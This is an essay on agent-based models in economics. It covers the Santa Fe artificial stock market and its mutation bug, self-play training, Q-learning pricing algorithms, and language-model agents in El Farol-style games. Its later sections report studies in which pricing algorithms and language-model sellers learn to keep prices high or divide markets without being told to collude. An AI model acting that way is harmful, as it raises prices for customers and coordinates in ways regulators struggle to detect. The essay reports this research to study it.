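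Arthur hadn't read Hayek when he began this work. Vaughn, in *Hayek's Theory of the Market Order*, quotes him as saying that the people who wrote to tell him he had merely rediscovered Austrian economics, Hayek's school, were essentially right. Vaughn agrees, but considers Walras's equations a poor example of a complex system because the people in them never interact with one another. Axtell (2016), in *Hayek Enriched by Complexity Enriched by Hayek*, notes that Hayek left most of his ideas in words, which makes them hard to model unambiguously, and recommends modelling them with simulations of many agents.

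### Can traders learn the equilibrium?

Financial economists usually assume that traders have *rational expectations*, meaning that their forecasts use all available information and are right on average, given the prices those forecasts produce. In the standard models, a share's price then equals its *fundamental value*, what its expected future dividends are worth today.

*Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market* (Arthur, Holland and colleagues, 1996) argues that traders can't reach such forecasts by reasoning alone. Today's price depends on what traders expect tomorrow's to be, which depends on what they think other traders will expect the day after, and so on. Identical traders who know they are identical can work out the answer, but traders who differ can't, however intelligent they are, because none of them knows how the others form their forecasts.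 They can only try out forecasting rules and keep the ones that work, like the people deciding whether to go to El Farol.

In *Complexity in Economic and Financial Markets*, Arthur describes the result as an ecology of expectations that may never stop changing. In his later work on complexity economics, he treats equilibrium as a special case, the state an economy reaches if expectations stop changing.

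A defender of rational expectations can accept that traders won't reach the equilibrium by reasoning, but argue that they will reach it by learning. Suppose that a share pays a dividend of 1 every year and the interest rate is 10 per cent, so its fundamental value is 10. Traders will pay the sum of next year's dividend and the price they expect next year, divided by 1.1. If they all wrongly expect a price of 20, they pay 19.09. If they then expect the latest price to continue, they pay 18.26 the next year. The gap between the price and 10 keeps shrinking by about 9 per cent a year, so the price moves towards the equilibrium even if the traders know no theory.

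If the traders instead follow trends, expecting the latest price plus 1.2 times its latest change, the price swings more and more widely around 10. In this example, it settles only if they multiply the latest change by less than 1.1. Whether learning leads to rational expectations therefore depends on the rules that traders use. The next question is whether trend-following survives when traders can also change their rules.

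According to Ehrentreich (2004), in *A Corrected Version of the Santa Fe Institute Artificial Stock Market Model*, the artificial market grew out of a disagreement about whether artificial traders would quickly learn the rational-expectations equilibrium. The economists Ramon Marimon and Thomas Sargent predicted that they would. In their earlier simulation, agents with classifier systems had to find a good to use as money, and they always settled on the one that was cheapest to store, as standard theory predicts. Holland and Arthur were not convinced, and in 1989 they began building a market to test the prediction.

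### The Santa Fe artificial stock market

The economist Blake LeBaron, who helped build the market, recalls in *Building the Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market* that the team wanted to build in as little as possible and rely mostly on evolution. In the 1996 version, 25 traders divide their money between a bond that pays fixed interest and a share that pays a varying dividend. Each period, the dividend keeps 95 per cent of its previous difference from its long-run average, and the program adds a random amount.

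Each trader has 100 forecasting rules. As in Holland's classifier systems, a rule's condition is a string of 1s, 0s and #s, but the rule produces a forecast instead of a signal. In one of the paper's examples, if the price has risen for three periods and is no more than 16 times the dividend divided by the interest rate, the rule forecasts that next period's price plus dividend will be 96 per cent of this period's.

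In the experiments, the conditions can refer to twelve facts about the market:

- Six *fundamental* facts compare the price with the dividend.
- Four *technical* facts indicate whether the price is above its own average over the last 5, 10, 100 or 500 periods.
- Two *control* facts never change, so they are useless for forecasting. One is always true and the other always false.

*Technical trading* is trading on patterns in past prices. If the traders find it useful, their rules should refer to the technical facts more often than to the controls.

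In every period, each trader finds the rules that match the state of the market and combines the forecasts of the most accurate ones. The number of shares the trader wants is

(forecast of price plus dividend − price × (1 + interest rate)) ÷ (aversion to risk × variance of the forecast)

The program then sets the price so that the traders' total demand equals the number of shares, which is one per trader. Suppose there are three traders, the interest rate is 10 per cent, and the formula's denominator is 4 for each of them. If they forecast 112, 114 and 116, the price is 100, and they want 0.5, 1 and 1.5 shares. If the most optimistic trader's forecast rises by 3.3, the price rises to 101. A trader can therefore help to make a forecast come true by acting on it.

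The traders learn at two speeds. After every period, the program updates the accuracy of the rules that matched. Much less often, a genetic algorithm replaces a trader's worst rules with offspring of better ones.

### Slow and fast revision

Arthur and colleagues compared two versions of the market. The genetic algorithm revised each trader's rules about every 1,000 periods in one version and about every 250 in the other. They ran each version 25 times for 250,000 periods. Two other settings differed between the versions, but the researchers later found that changing the revision rate alone gave essentially the same results.

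First they checked the program. When they fixed every rule at the forecast that theory prescribes, the market produced the rational-expectations price. When they showed traders a series of such prices, the traders learned roughly the right forecasts.

When traders revised their forecasts slowly, the forecasts converged to rational expectations, although they had started with random errors. Trading volume was low, and the forecasts gradually stopped referring to technical facts. A trader with an unusual forecast had little effect on the price, which mostly reflected everyone else's forecasts, so the unusual forecast turned out to be wrong.

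With fast revision, references to technical facts increased until about period 150,000 and then stayed at that level. Informal runs of a million periods showed no decline. The paper attributes this to rules supporting one another. If enough traders happen to have rules that forecast a continued rise, they buy, the price goes up, and the rules prove accurate.

The market with fast revision also looked more like a real one. Very large price changes were more common than under a bell curve, and both volatility and trading volume came in clusters, as they did for IBM shares. Volume was about three times as high as with slow revision. (The paper calls it 300 per cent larger, but its own figures give 216 per cent.)

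Arthur and colleagues also describe temporary bubbles and crashes, but the bubbles and crashes were small. The standard deviation of returns was 2.1007 with fast revision and 2.1002 with slow revision. The graph of the bubbles doubles the deviations from the equilibrium price to make them easier to see.

They concluded that academic economists and traders are both right about markets, but in different regimes. They also reported that the complex regime persisted when they changed the parameters and the learning mechanism, and was not an artefact of the model's design.

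### A bias in the mutations

Ehrentreich rebuilt the market from its published source code and found a flaw in how the genetic algorithm mutated rules. He used the settings from *Time series properties of an artificial stock market* (LeBaron, Arthur and Palmer, 1999), a later study of the same market that also found several features of real prices.

When the program selected a symbol in a condition for mutation, it changed a 1 or a 0 to # two times in three, and a # to a 1 or a 0 two times in three. These rates keep the average share of #s constant only if half the symbols are already #s, although LeBaron and colleagues stated that mutation kept the share constant.

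Suppose the program mutates 1,000 symbols, of which 950 are #s and 50 are digits (1s or 0s). About 633 of the #s become digits and about 33 of the digits become #s, so the number of digits rises from 50 to 650. Repeated mutation alone would eventually turn half of all symbols into digits, so rules would refer to more facts whether or not this improved their forecasts.

Other parts of the program kept removing digits, but the share of digits settled at a higher level when the program bred new rules more often. Fast revision therefore produced more references to technical facts even if they were worthless. References to fundamental facts rose just as much, as one would expect if the cause was a general bias rather than traders discovering trends.

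The control facts could have exposed the problem, because the bias affects all conditions equally. But the graph that Arthur and colleagues give as evidence for technical trading compares the fast market with the slow one, and the bias alone would make the two markets differ.

Ehrentreich wrote a new mutation procedure that leaves the average share of digits unchanged. With it, his traders eventually stopped using any conditions at every revision rate he tested, and used only the latest price and dividend, as Marimon and Sargent had predicted. Some took a very long time because all their rules had come to contain the same useless digit, which crossing those rules with each other can't remove.

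He also checked that his traders could still use conditions when there was a reason to. When the dividend alternated regularly between high and low, they learned to use some of the facts, forecast prices better than traders without conditions, and became richer. With random dividends, traders with the old and the new mutation procedures earned the same.

The effect on prices was less clear. In the table, excess kurtosis measures how common extreme changes are compared with a bell curve, which has an excess kurtosis of zero. The figures describe what remains of price plus dividend after subtracting a forecast based on the previous period.

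| Market | Periods between revisions | Excess kurtosis | Runs with clustered volatility | Correlation with previous period | Trading volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 0.07 | 44% | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Original | 250 | 0.32 | 100% | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Corrected | 1,000 | 0.00 | 20% | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Corrected | 250 | 0.00 | 40% | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Corrected | 20 | 0.05 | 48% | 0.03 | 0.88 |
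| Corrected | 1 | 9.05 | 100% | 0.49 | 1.36 |

The corrected market behaves almost the same at the two revision rates that Arthur and colleagues compared. Extreme price changes become common only when traders revise their rules far more often. Ehrentreich concludes that the builders of the market were "almost right, but for the wrong reason", because fast learning does produce a complex regime, but technical trading doesn't cause it.

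That seems fair, with one reservation about the fastest setting. When traders revise their rules every period, each period's residual is strongly correlated with the one before, which is not true of real share prices. Ehrentreich suggests that the model may break down at that speed. When traders revise every two periods, the correlation is only 0.06 and 84 per cent of runs still show clustered volatility, so this setting provides better evidence for a complex regime.

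In *A Prisoner's Dilemma Causes Technical Trading*, Joshi, Parker and Bedau report that traders in this market use technical rules because each earns more by doing so whatever the others do, although all would earn more if nobody used them. This is hard to reconcile with Ehrentreich's finding that conditions brought no advantage, but the two studies compared different groups of traders. Repeating the comparison with the corrected mutations would help resolve the disagreement.

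Traders may also use technical rules that don't help them. Ehrentreich's later book, *Agent-Based Modeling*, applies results from population genetics to the market and concludes that when selection is weak, evolution doesn't guarantee that only the best trading rules survive. Useless rules can then spread by chance, like the neutral mutants in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If so, the popularity of technical trading among real traders is poor evidence that it works.

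### Four tests for a pattern prediction

The history of this market suggests that a pattern prediction has to exclude some outcomes. "Markets become complex if traders learn fast enough" excludes very little, because anyone defending it can explain a calm market by saying that the traders weren't learning fast enough. The prediction that extreme price changes become more common when traders revise their rules every 250 periods instead of every 1,000 does exclude something, and results from the corrected market refuted it.

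A pattern prediction should also *beat a simple baseline*. For technical trading, the right baseline was the number of technical conditions that would appear if they were useless, which anyone could have estimated from the control facts or the mutation probabilities. Baselines matter for the other results too. The test for clustered volatility gives a false alarm in about one run in 20, so one or two of the 25 runs should show clustering by chance. In the corrected market with the slowest revision, five did, so some clustering remains even where prices are very close to rational expectations.

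The pattern should *hold in new runs*. The Santa Fe results held in 25 runs with different random numbers, as did the distribution of attendance at El Farol in repeated runs. However, repeating a simulation only guards against chance results. Every run of the original market contained the same biased mutations, so more runs would have repeated the same error.

Finally, the pattern should *survive changes in modelling details* that have no economic meaning. No theory of traders implies that a # should turn into a digit two times in three. Arthur and colleagues varied the model and found the complex regime robust, but they did not vary the part that mattered. The pattern that held up best after Ehrentreich's correction is that trading volume rises as traders revise their rules more often. Even this effect is much smaller over the original range, where revising every 250 periods instead of every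 1,000 raises volume by 11 per cent rather than doubling it.

Ehrentreich points out that an outsider could find the flaw only because the source code was available. Modellers can't test every detail of their own programs, so publishing the code is in practice part of this test.

Passing all four tests would still not make the market's regimes useful for forecasting real prices. Arthur and colleagues note that a period in the model need not correspond to a trading day, so nobody knows whether real traders revise their rules every 20 periods or every 1,000. If researchers can't measure a control parameter, they can use it to explain a regime after the event but not to predict one. The minority game avoids this problem because an experimenter can count the agents and set their memory.

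### Can an agent-based model fit anything?

Critics of agent-based models object that a modeller who can choose the agents, their rules and every parameter can reproduce any data. This objection is strong against models that have only matched facts already known. Clustered volatility was already known, and several very different models reproduce it, including the Santa Fe market.

But a particular model can't fit every set of data once its rules are fixed. If only the revision rate can change, the corrected market doesn't match real share prices at any of the four rates in the table. At the three slower rates, extreme changes are too rare, and at the fastest, successive residuals are too strongly correlated. A modeller who adjusts one parameter to match one feature of the data and then checks the other features is therefore running a test that the model can fail.

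Predicting data that nobody used to build the model is harder still. Economists test this by *calibrating* a model, that is, choosing its parameters from measurements up to a certain date, and then comparing its forecasts with what happened afterwards. *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) presents a detailed model of the Austrian economy built from national accounts, census data and other official statistics. The model's forecasts of quantities such as economic growth were about as accurate as those of standard statistical and macroeconomic models. This suggests that the model wasn't so flexible that it could fit anything, because such a model would also have fitted chance events in the past data and would normally forecast badly.

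This kind of test is less reassuring when agents learn, because they may change after the calibration. In some early experiments, Arthur and colleagues saved the forecasting rules of successful traders and put those traders back into the market much later. The traders then did worse than average, because the market had changed. A model calibrated to traders' current beliefs would go out of date in the same way. Forecasters have a better chance if they calibrate how traders revise their beliefs, since that process can stay the same while the beliefs change.

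## AI systems that learn against each other: self-play and pricing

Engineers and companies also build programs that learn against one another, for example to win games or set profitable prices. Many use reinforcement learning, in which the program observes a *state*, takes an *action* and receives a *reward* at each step, and then the state changes. The standard theory assumes a *stationary* environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same chance of producing each reward and each next state. The program can then estimate how much each action is worth and improve those estimates with experience.

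### When the environment is another learner

A second learner makes the environment non-stationary. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, describe a market in which two shops sell the same product, have no costs, and can charge either 0.50 or 2. Customers buy from the cheaper shop, or equally from both if the prices match, and they buy more when the price is low. Each shop's profit is:

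| | The other charges 2 | The other charges 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| You charge 2 | 1 | 0 |
| You charge 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.625 |

Suppose a shop learns that a price of 2 earns 1 while its rival also charges 2. If the rival then learns to charge 0.50, a price of 2 earns nothing. The shop's records of past earnings are still accurate, but they no longer predict what a price of 2 will earn. Adding the rival's last price to the state helps only while the rival keeps responding to prices in the same way.

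*Q-learning* is a popular method that keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each state. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) explains that a single Q-learner in a stationary environment provably finds the best policy if it experiments enough, but that no such guarantee exists for several Q-learners in a game. Researchers therefore have to run the learners and check afterwards whether their behaviour settled and, if so, on what.

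### Training against copies of itself

In *self-play*, a program trains against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. But training can also cycle through the same strategies. Suppose the first version of a rock-paper-scissors program always plays rock, and each new version trains only against the one before. The second version learns to play paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock. Each new version beats its predecessor in every game, but the fourth is identical to the first. An engineer who tested each version only against its predecessor would miss this lack of progress.

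Training against all the earlier versions, a method called fictitious play, breaks the cycle. Against an equal mix of rock and paper, the best reply is still paper. Scissors does as well as paper only when the pool contains twice as many paper players as rock players. The pool gradually approaches one third of each move, a mixture that no opponent can exploit.

The company DeepMind used a more elaborate pool to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy video game StarCraft II. As KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes, the training league had three groups of agents, which all began by imitating human games:

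- *Main agents* trained against themselves and all past players.
- *Main exploiters* trained only against the main agents, so they learned to attack the main agents' weaknesses.
- *League exploiters* trained against all past players.

Each agent periodically added a frozen copy of itself to the league, so new agents still had to beat old strategies. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that AlphaStar was rated above 99.8 per cent of officially ranked human players. That rating doesn't show how much the league contributed, because AlphaStar also learned from human games. DeepMind (2019) reports that its agents, when trained only to imitate human players, beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95 per cent of games.

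*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes a hide-and-seek experiment in which each side's success created a new problem for the other. Hiders learned to build shelters out of movable boxes, and seekers then learned to use ramps to get over the walls. The researchers counted six such phases. Someone who knew the rules could reasonably have expected a series of strategies and counter-strategies, but the objective, which was only to hide or to find, gave no indication that ramps would be used.

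### Games shaped like spinning tops

In hide-and-seek and StarCraft, players seem to get better while, at any given level of skill, some styles beat others in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that many real games are shaped like a spinning top, wide in the middle and narrow at both ends, where height represents skill and width represents the number of such cycles. They prove that a broad class of games has this shape, and they found it in data on nine games.

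The shape explains why training needs a population. An agent that beats one opponent may only have switched to another strategy in the same ring, without becoming more skilled. An agent that beats every strategy in the ring must be better than all of them, but it can train to do this only if the population contains the whole ring. A game with wide rings therefore needs a large population.

*JiangJun* (2023) tested the spinning-top shape on more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess) from an online platform. Cycling was much stronger among players with middling ratings, as the shape predicts. The players were human, so the pattern can't be an artefact of training a program.

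A forecaster could therefore predict that skill will rise in such games if the pool of opponents is varied enough, and that players of similar strength will beat one another in cycles, mostly at middling levels of skill. The particular strategies are much harder to predict. Equilibrium analysis works reasonably well for these games. Training in a two-player zero-sum game should aim for an equilibrium mixture of strategies, and DeepMind chose the agents it sent against professional players from a "Nash distribution" over its league. But it is wrong to assume that a program reaches equilibrium by learning to beat its latest opponent.

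### Sellers that learn to charge more

Sellers can all gain at their customers' expense, so they are not in a zero-sum game. Calvano and colleagues tested whether Q-learning programs would discover this shared gain without communicating or being told to cooperate.

In their main experiment, two sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to make. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) gives the benchmark figures for this market. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, each seller charges 1.47 and earns 0.223. If the two acted as a monopoly, each would charge 1.93 and earn 0.338.

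Each seller chooses from 15 prices, which run from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. The state consists of both sellers' prices in the previous round, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states and 3,375 estimates to learn. After each round, a seller revises one of them:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × highest estimate in the next state)

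The learning rate α is 0.15, and the weight on the future δ is 0.95. The sellers begin by choosing every price at random and experiment less and less, so after a million rounds they choose at random about 2 per cent of the time. A session ends when neither seller's preferred price in any state has changed for 100,000 rounds.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the *profit gain*:

(average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

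The profit measure is 0 at the competitive equilibrium and 1 under monopoly. It averaged 0.85 over 1,000 sessions, or about 0.32 in profit per seller, and stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 across different learning speeds and amounts of experimentation. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

Zero is too low a baseline for this measure, though. Den Boer and colleagues point out that a seller who assumes its rival picks prices at random will charge 1.58. If both sellers did this without coordinating, their profit gain under the demand formula would be about 0.38, still far below the observed 0.85.

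The average was much more regular than the individual sessions. Both sellers settled on the same constant price in only 28 per cent of sessions. In another 37 per cent they settled on two different prices, and in the rest their prices cycled. The sellers' strategies also varied so much between sessions that averaging them produced no recognisable pattern.

To find out what was keeping prices high, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single round, then let it return to its learned strategy. When both had been charging 1.78, the other seller responded by cutting its price by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the first cut. Prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced that seller's long-run profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. After a small forced cut, both sellers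 went even lower in the next round, which is hard to explain if prices were simply drifting back to their earlier level.

A forecast of 1.47 would have been badly wrong, mainly because it came from the one-shot game and the sellers were playing a repeated one. Like the repeated prisoner's dilemma, repeated pricing has both cooperative and competitive equilibria. Prices are high in the cooperative ones, so equilibrium theory allows high prices but doesn't predict them. In about half of the sessions, each seller was playing a best reply to the other, and on average the sellers lost only 0.2 per cent by not replying perfectly.

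### High prices without punishment

Banchio and Mantegazza show that learning programs can also keep prices high when they have no memory and so can't punish each other. They call the mechanism *spontaneous coupling*, and it depends on an error in the programs' estimates.

The two shops with prices of 0.50 and 2 can illustrate it. Suppose that each shop considers only its immediate profit, and that both expect to earn 1 from the high price. Occasional tests of the low price, which earn 1.25 while the other shop charges 2, have raised their estimate for the low price to 1.10. Both therefore switch to 0.50, and each now earns 0.625. If each shop moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards what it earns, this happens:

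| Rounds at the low price | Estimate for 0.50 | Estimate for 2, updated only when charged | Estimate for 2, updated every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

After three rounds, shops that learn only from the price they charged go back to charging 2. Because both return at the same time, neither has found out that charging 2 earns nothing when the rival charges 0.50. The shops experiment independently, but their estimates move together because each shop's profit depends on both prices.

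The last column shows shops that also work out what the other price would have earned. Their estimate for the high price falls quickly, and they stay at 0.50. Banchio and Mantegazza prove a general result: if a game has one action that is best whatever the others do, a program that updates all its estimates equally fast will learn that action, provided all players keep trying every action occasionally. Earlier simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found the same contrast between the two ways of updating.

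Equilibrium analysis fails here. Shops without memory can't make tomorrow's price depend on today's, which rules out the high-price equilibria of the repeated game. The low price is each shop's best choice in every round, yet the shops still charge the high price much of the time.

Coupling is probably not the main cause of the high prices that Calvano and colleagues found. It doesn't require memory, so if it were the main cause, prices should have stayed high when the researchers removed the sellers' memory. Instead, the profit gain fell to little more than the coarse grid of prices would produce by itself. The gain also fell, to 0.16, when they lowered the weight on future profits to 0.35, as one would expect if the threat of punishment had been keeping prices up.

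### Thresholds for experimentation

Banchio and Mantegazza were able to predict when coupling occurs by approximating the learning process with differential equations. They replaced each random update with its average:

rate of change of an estimate = α × how often the program tries the action × (expected return − current estimate)

When updates are small and frequent, the program's path stays close to the solution of these equations. The middle term causes the coupling, because the estimate for a rarely tried action hardly changes.

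They applied the equations to a game in which two players have 2 dollars each and decide whether to put the money into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Keeping the money always pays more, so in the one-shot equilibrium nobody contributes, whatever g is. The equations give a threshold instead:

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

Players who choose at random more often than a threshold rate end up keeping their money from any starting point. Below the threshold, some starting points lead to lasting cooperation. When g is 1.8, the threshold is 67 per cent, whereas programmers typically set the rate of random choice to 10 per cent or less. At 10 per cent, the paper's formula implies that cooperating players prefer to contribute 86 per cent of the time if g is 1.2 and 99 per cent if g is 1.8, compared with zero in the one-shot equilibrium for both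 values. The formula closely matched the paper's simulations.

This predicts the regime and the average, but not the trajectory. The proof assumes that both players start with the same estimates. If they don't, the equations can produce chaos, though with similar averages over time. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) objects that equations that leave out chance can't explain the random swings that keep recurring in simulations, and that averaging over those swings can lead to different predictions. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) relies on simulations instead of a formula when the two players experiment at different rates.

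Den Boer and colleagues found similar thresholds for sellers with memory. They simplified the market of Calvano and colleagues to two prices, competitive and monopoly, which leaves only 16 possible strategies. They then calculated which pairs of strategies are in equilibrium when each seller sometimes picks a price at random:

| Strategy of both sellers | In equilibrium when random choices make up | First possible round | Share of runs ending there |
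|---|---|---|---|
| Always charge the competitive price | any share | 1 | 3.6% |
| Charge the monopoly price until someone doesn't, then never again | less than 51.5% | 6,633 | 2.4% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | less than 29.2% | 12,308 | 41% |

The sellers experimented less over time on a known schedule, so the researchers could calculate when each equilibrium would become possible. They predicted that win-stay, lose-shift would become possible at round 12,308. In 1,000 simulated runs, hardly any pair of sellers used that strategy before then, and the share of pairs using it then began to grow. The prediction was specific enough that the simulations could easily have refuted it.

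But about 53 per cent of the runs ended in pairs of strategies that are not in equilibrium. The equilibrium calculation correctly gave the earliest time at which punishment strategies could take hold, but not how often they would. Den Boer and colleagues also argue that strategies without reward and punishment can produce the same dip and recovery after a forced price cut. If so, the dip in the original experiment doesn't prove that the sellers had learned to punish. It seems that some pairs of programs learn real punishment strategies, while many others stop learning at high prices for no strategic reason.

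The number of prices that sellers can choose from also affects the outcome. *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* simulates sellers that take turns setting prices. With few prices available, they can reach a collusive equilibrium. As the number grows, they more often end up in price cycles that stay above the competitive level.

A more practical objection is that the algorithms learn very slowly. In Calvano and colleagues' study, sellers with middling settings needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle, or 97 years if they change prices once an hour. Experimenting less doesn't solve the problem. When den Boer and colleagues made experimentation fade 100 times faster in the two-price market, the share of runs that ended in either punishment strategy fell from 46 per cent to 1 per cent. The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that both firms would have to commit to the same algorithm,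 with the same settings and starting at the same moment, even though another simple pricing rule outperforms it. It concludes that competition authorities have no reason yet to be very suspicious of pricing algorithms, unless firms use them to carry out an agreement or write them with collusion in mind.

### German petrol stations

Evidence from a real market is less reassuring. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied how German petrol stations' margins changed after pricing software became widely available in 2017.

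The researchers couldn't observe which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in pricing. They looked at how often a station changed its price and how quickly it responded to competitors, to the cost of crude oil and to the weather (summarised in Clark and Ershov, 2023, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*). They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures shifted within four weeks. About a fifth of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

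Stations that adopt the software may differ from the rest in other ways. To account for this, the researchers used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted it, assuming that a brand's head office influences adoption but does not respond to conditions at a single station. They estimate that the software raised margins by about 15 per cent.

The increase came from stations with local competitors. Stations without competitors did not gain, as they should have if the software were just better at judging demand. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and then by almost 40 per cent. Stations in those markets also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

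An equilibrium analysis of a single day's competition would miss this. Treating the competition as a repeated game accounts for it well, because a station gains little from a price cut that its neighbour matches at once. Coupling alone would not require stations to react to one another. But the study can't show that the programs learned to match cuts, because a supplier could have written that rule into the software. The researchers also couldn't see whether neighbouring stations used the same product. If they did, the supplier might have been coordinating their prices, which would explain the result without separate learners.

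### Sellers that use language models

The objection that training takes too long doesn't apply to sellers that use large language models, which can set sensible prices without first experimenting for hundreds of thousands of rounds. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes long training and the risk of exploitation by competitors as practical barriers for Q-learning sellers, and examines what happens with AI systems that avoid these barriers.

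In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer report that sellers using these models to set prices quickly reach prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small, apparently harmless changes in the wording of the models' instructions substantially affected how high prices went. The researchers traced part of the effect to concerns about starting a price war. They found similar behaviour in auctions.

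Sellers have reason to worry about a price war only if rivals can respond later, so the one-shot equilibrium doesn't fit this case. A repeated game fits better, but it allows a wide range of prices, and rewording the sellers' instructions can change which of those prices they set even when every payoff stays the same. Someone who knew the costs, the demand and the number of sellers could therefore predict that prices would probably be above the competitive level, but would need to see the instructions and test them to predict how far above.

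Language-model sellers can also avoid competing by specialising. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), they chose how much of each of several products to sell, and they divided the market between them. Banchio and Mantegazza show that coupling can also lead much simpler programs to split a market, using a model in which advertisers bid for search keywords. An investigator who found a divided market would therefore have to examine how the programs learn, or read their instructions, to find out why they had stopped competing.

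## Populations of language-model agents

A Q-learning seller adapts by revising its table of estimates. A *language-model agent* is a large language model that repeatedly chooses actions and sees some of their results. It usually adapts by responding to new text during an experiment, which can include recent results, messages from other agents and notes it wrote earlier. Its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds to text, usually stay fixed after training. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, describe this adaptation as in-context learning. They also point out that these agents, unlike ordinary reinforcement learners, start with extensive knowledge, including assumptions about social behaviour.

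How far a population of language-model agents co-evolves in Holland's sense depends on what the agents retain from one round to the next. If they see only the latest messages, each agent applies the same rule in every round and only its input changes. If they also see a record of recent rounds, each agent's rule resembles a strategy in Axelrod's experiments, because the model's weights fix the probability of each action after every possible record. Agents that write notes to themselves come closer to Holland's idea, because a note can contain a plan that nobody listed beforehand.

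Full co-evolution would require the agents' weights, instructions or tools to change in response to results while the agents interact. An operator might copy the instructions of the most successful agents and reword them slightly, as Holland's genetic algorithm did with rules. In the experiments below, the weights and basic instructions stay fixed. The agents can set off feedback loops in one another's behaviour, but selection never replaces their strategies. These experiments therefore test whether a forecaster can predict the behaviour of complicated agents, but they provide little evidence about agents that keep changing their rules.

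### Twenty agents at the El Farol bar

Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, placed 20 agents, all run by GPT-4o, on a 50-by-50 grid with a 10-by-10 bar in the middle. At each of 1,000 steps, an agent could move one square or stay put, send a message to agents within five squares, and write a short note to itself for the next step. The bar became uncomfortable when 12 or more of the 20 agents (60 per cent) were inside, and only the agents inside received this information.

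The instructions didn't tell Takata's agents to visit the bar, but most of them did. In all ten runs, attendance rose to the threshold and then settled slightly above it, so the bar was usually a little too crowded. Attendance among Arthur's 100 agents averaged exactly 60. The comparison is loose, because Takata's agents came and went during a single evening and didn't have to forecast next week's attendance.

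Agents inside the bar stayed put 76.5 per cent of the time when it was comfortable and 42.4 per cent when it was crowded, which helps to explain why attendance stopped rising. Agents outside stayed put 39.0 per cent of the time when the bar was comfortable and 81.2 per cent when it was crowded. Takata and colleagues interpret this as agents waiting for the crowd to thin, but agents outside could learn about the crowd only from an agent that had just left. The bar was also crowded mostly late in a run, when the agents most inclined to enter were already inside, so the difference may partly reflect which agents were still outside.

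The agents also gathered in groups before they filled the bar. This order means little by itself, because a dozen agents in a bar ten squares wide are almost bound to count as a group. Better evidence comes from a comparison in which the researchers changed only the word "bar" to "library". The delay between grouping and crowding then centred on zero, and the agents mostly walked in individually. A forecaster who knew only the grid, the threshold and the possible moves would have missed this difference.

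### Three or four agents against a random baseline

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, kept closer to Arthur's problem. In each of 30 to 100 rounds, three or four agents independently decided whether to go to a bar with room for one or two. They saw the attendance in the last five to ten rounds but couldn't communicate. The baseline agents went at random, each with a probability equal to the bar's capacity divided by the number of agents.

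When four agents each decide whether to go to a bar with room for two, agents that choose at random overcrowd it in 31 per cent of rounds. Small models such as GPT-3.5 overcrowded it in 53.8 per cent, and large ones such as GPT-4 in 72.5 per cent. Mori and Johnson suggest that more capable agents can do worse as a group because they reason alike and so act alike.

The baseline is a reasonable target for someone who runs the bar, but each agent's goal was to earn points. An agent gained a point for going when there was room or staying at home when the bar was overcrowded, and lost a point otherwise. If the other three each go half the time, an agent wins half the time by going and only an eighth of the time by staying at home. Agents seeking points should therefore go more than half the time. In the Nash equilibrium where all four use the same probability, each goes about 65 per cent of the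 time, and the bar is overcrowded in about 57 per cent of rounds. The small models came close to this.

That makes the equilibrium a much better forecast than the random baseline for the small models, but only if the forecaster picks the right equilibrium. The same three agents going every time is also an equilibrium. None of them would gain by staying at home, because the bar would then have room and the agent would lose a point for missing it, just as it does for going when the bar is overcrowded. Equilibrium analysis therefore allows the bar to be overcrowded never, always or any fraction of the time in between.

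The figure of 72.5 per cent for large models needs checking. A bar with room for two is overcrowded only when at least three of the four agents attend, so if this happens in 72.5 per cent of rounds, the average agent is in an overcrowded bar in at least 54 per cent of rounds. Yet when Mori and Johnson sorted agents by behaviour, 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent, large-model runs fell into a cluster whose members were in an overcrowded bar in an average of 21 per cent of rounds. The two figures can hardly come from the same runs. Mori and Johnson also warn that the runs with small and large models differed in ways other than model size, so the claim that larger models coordinate worse is weak until someone repeats the comparison.

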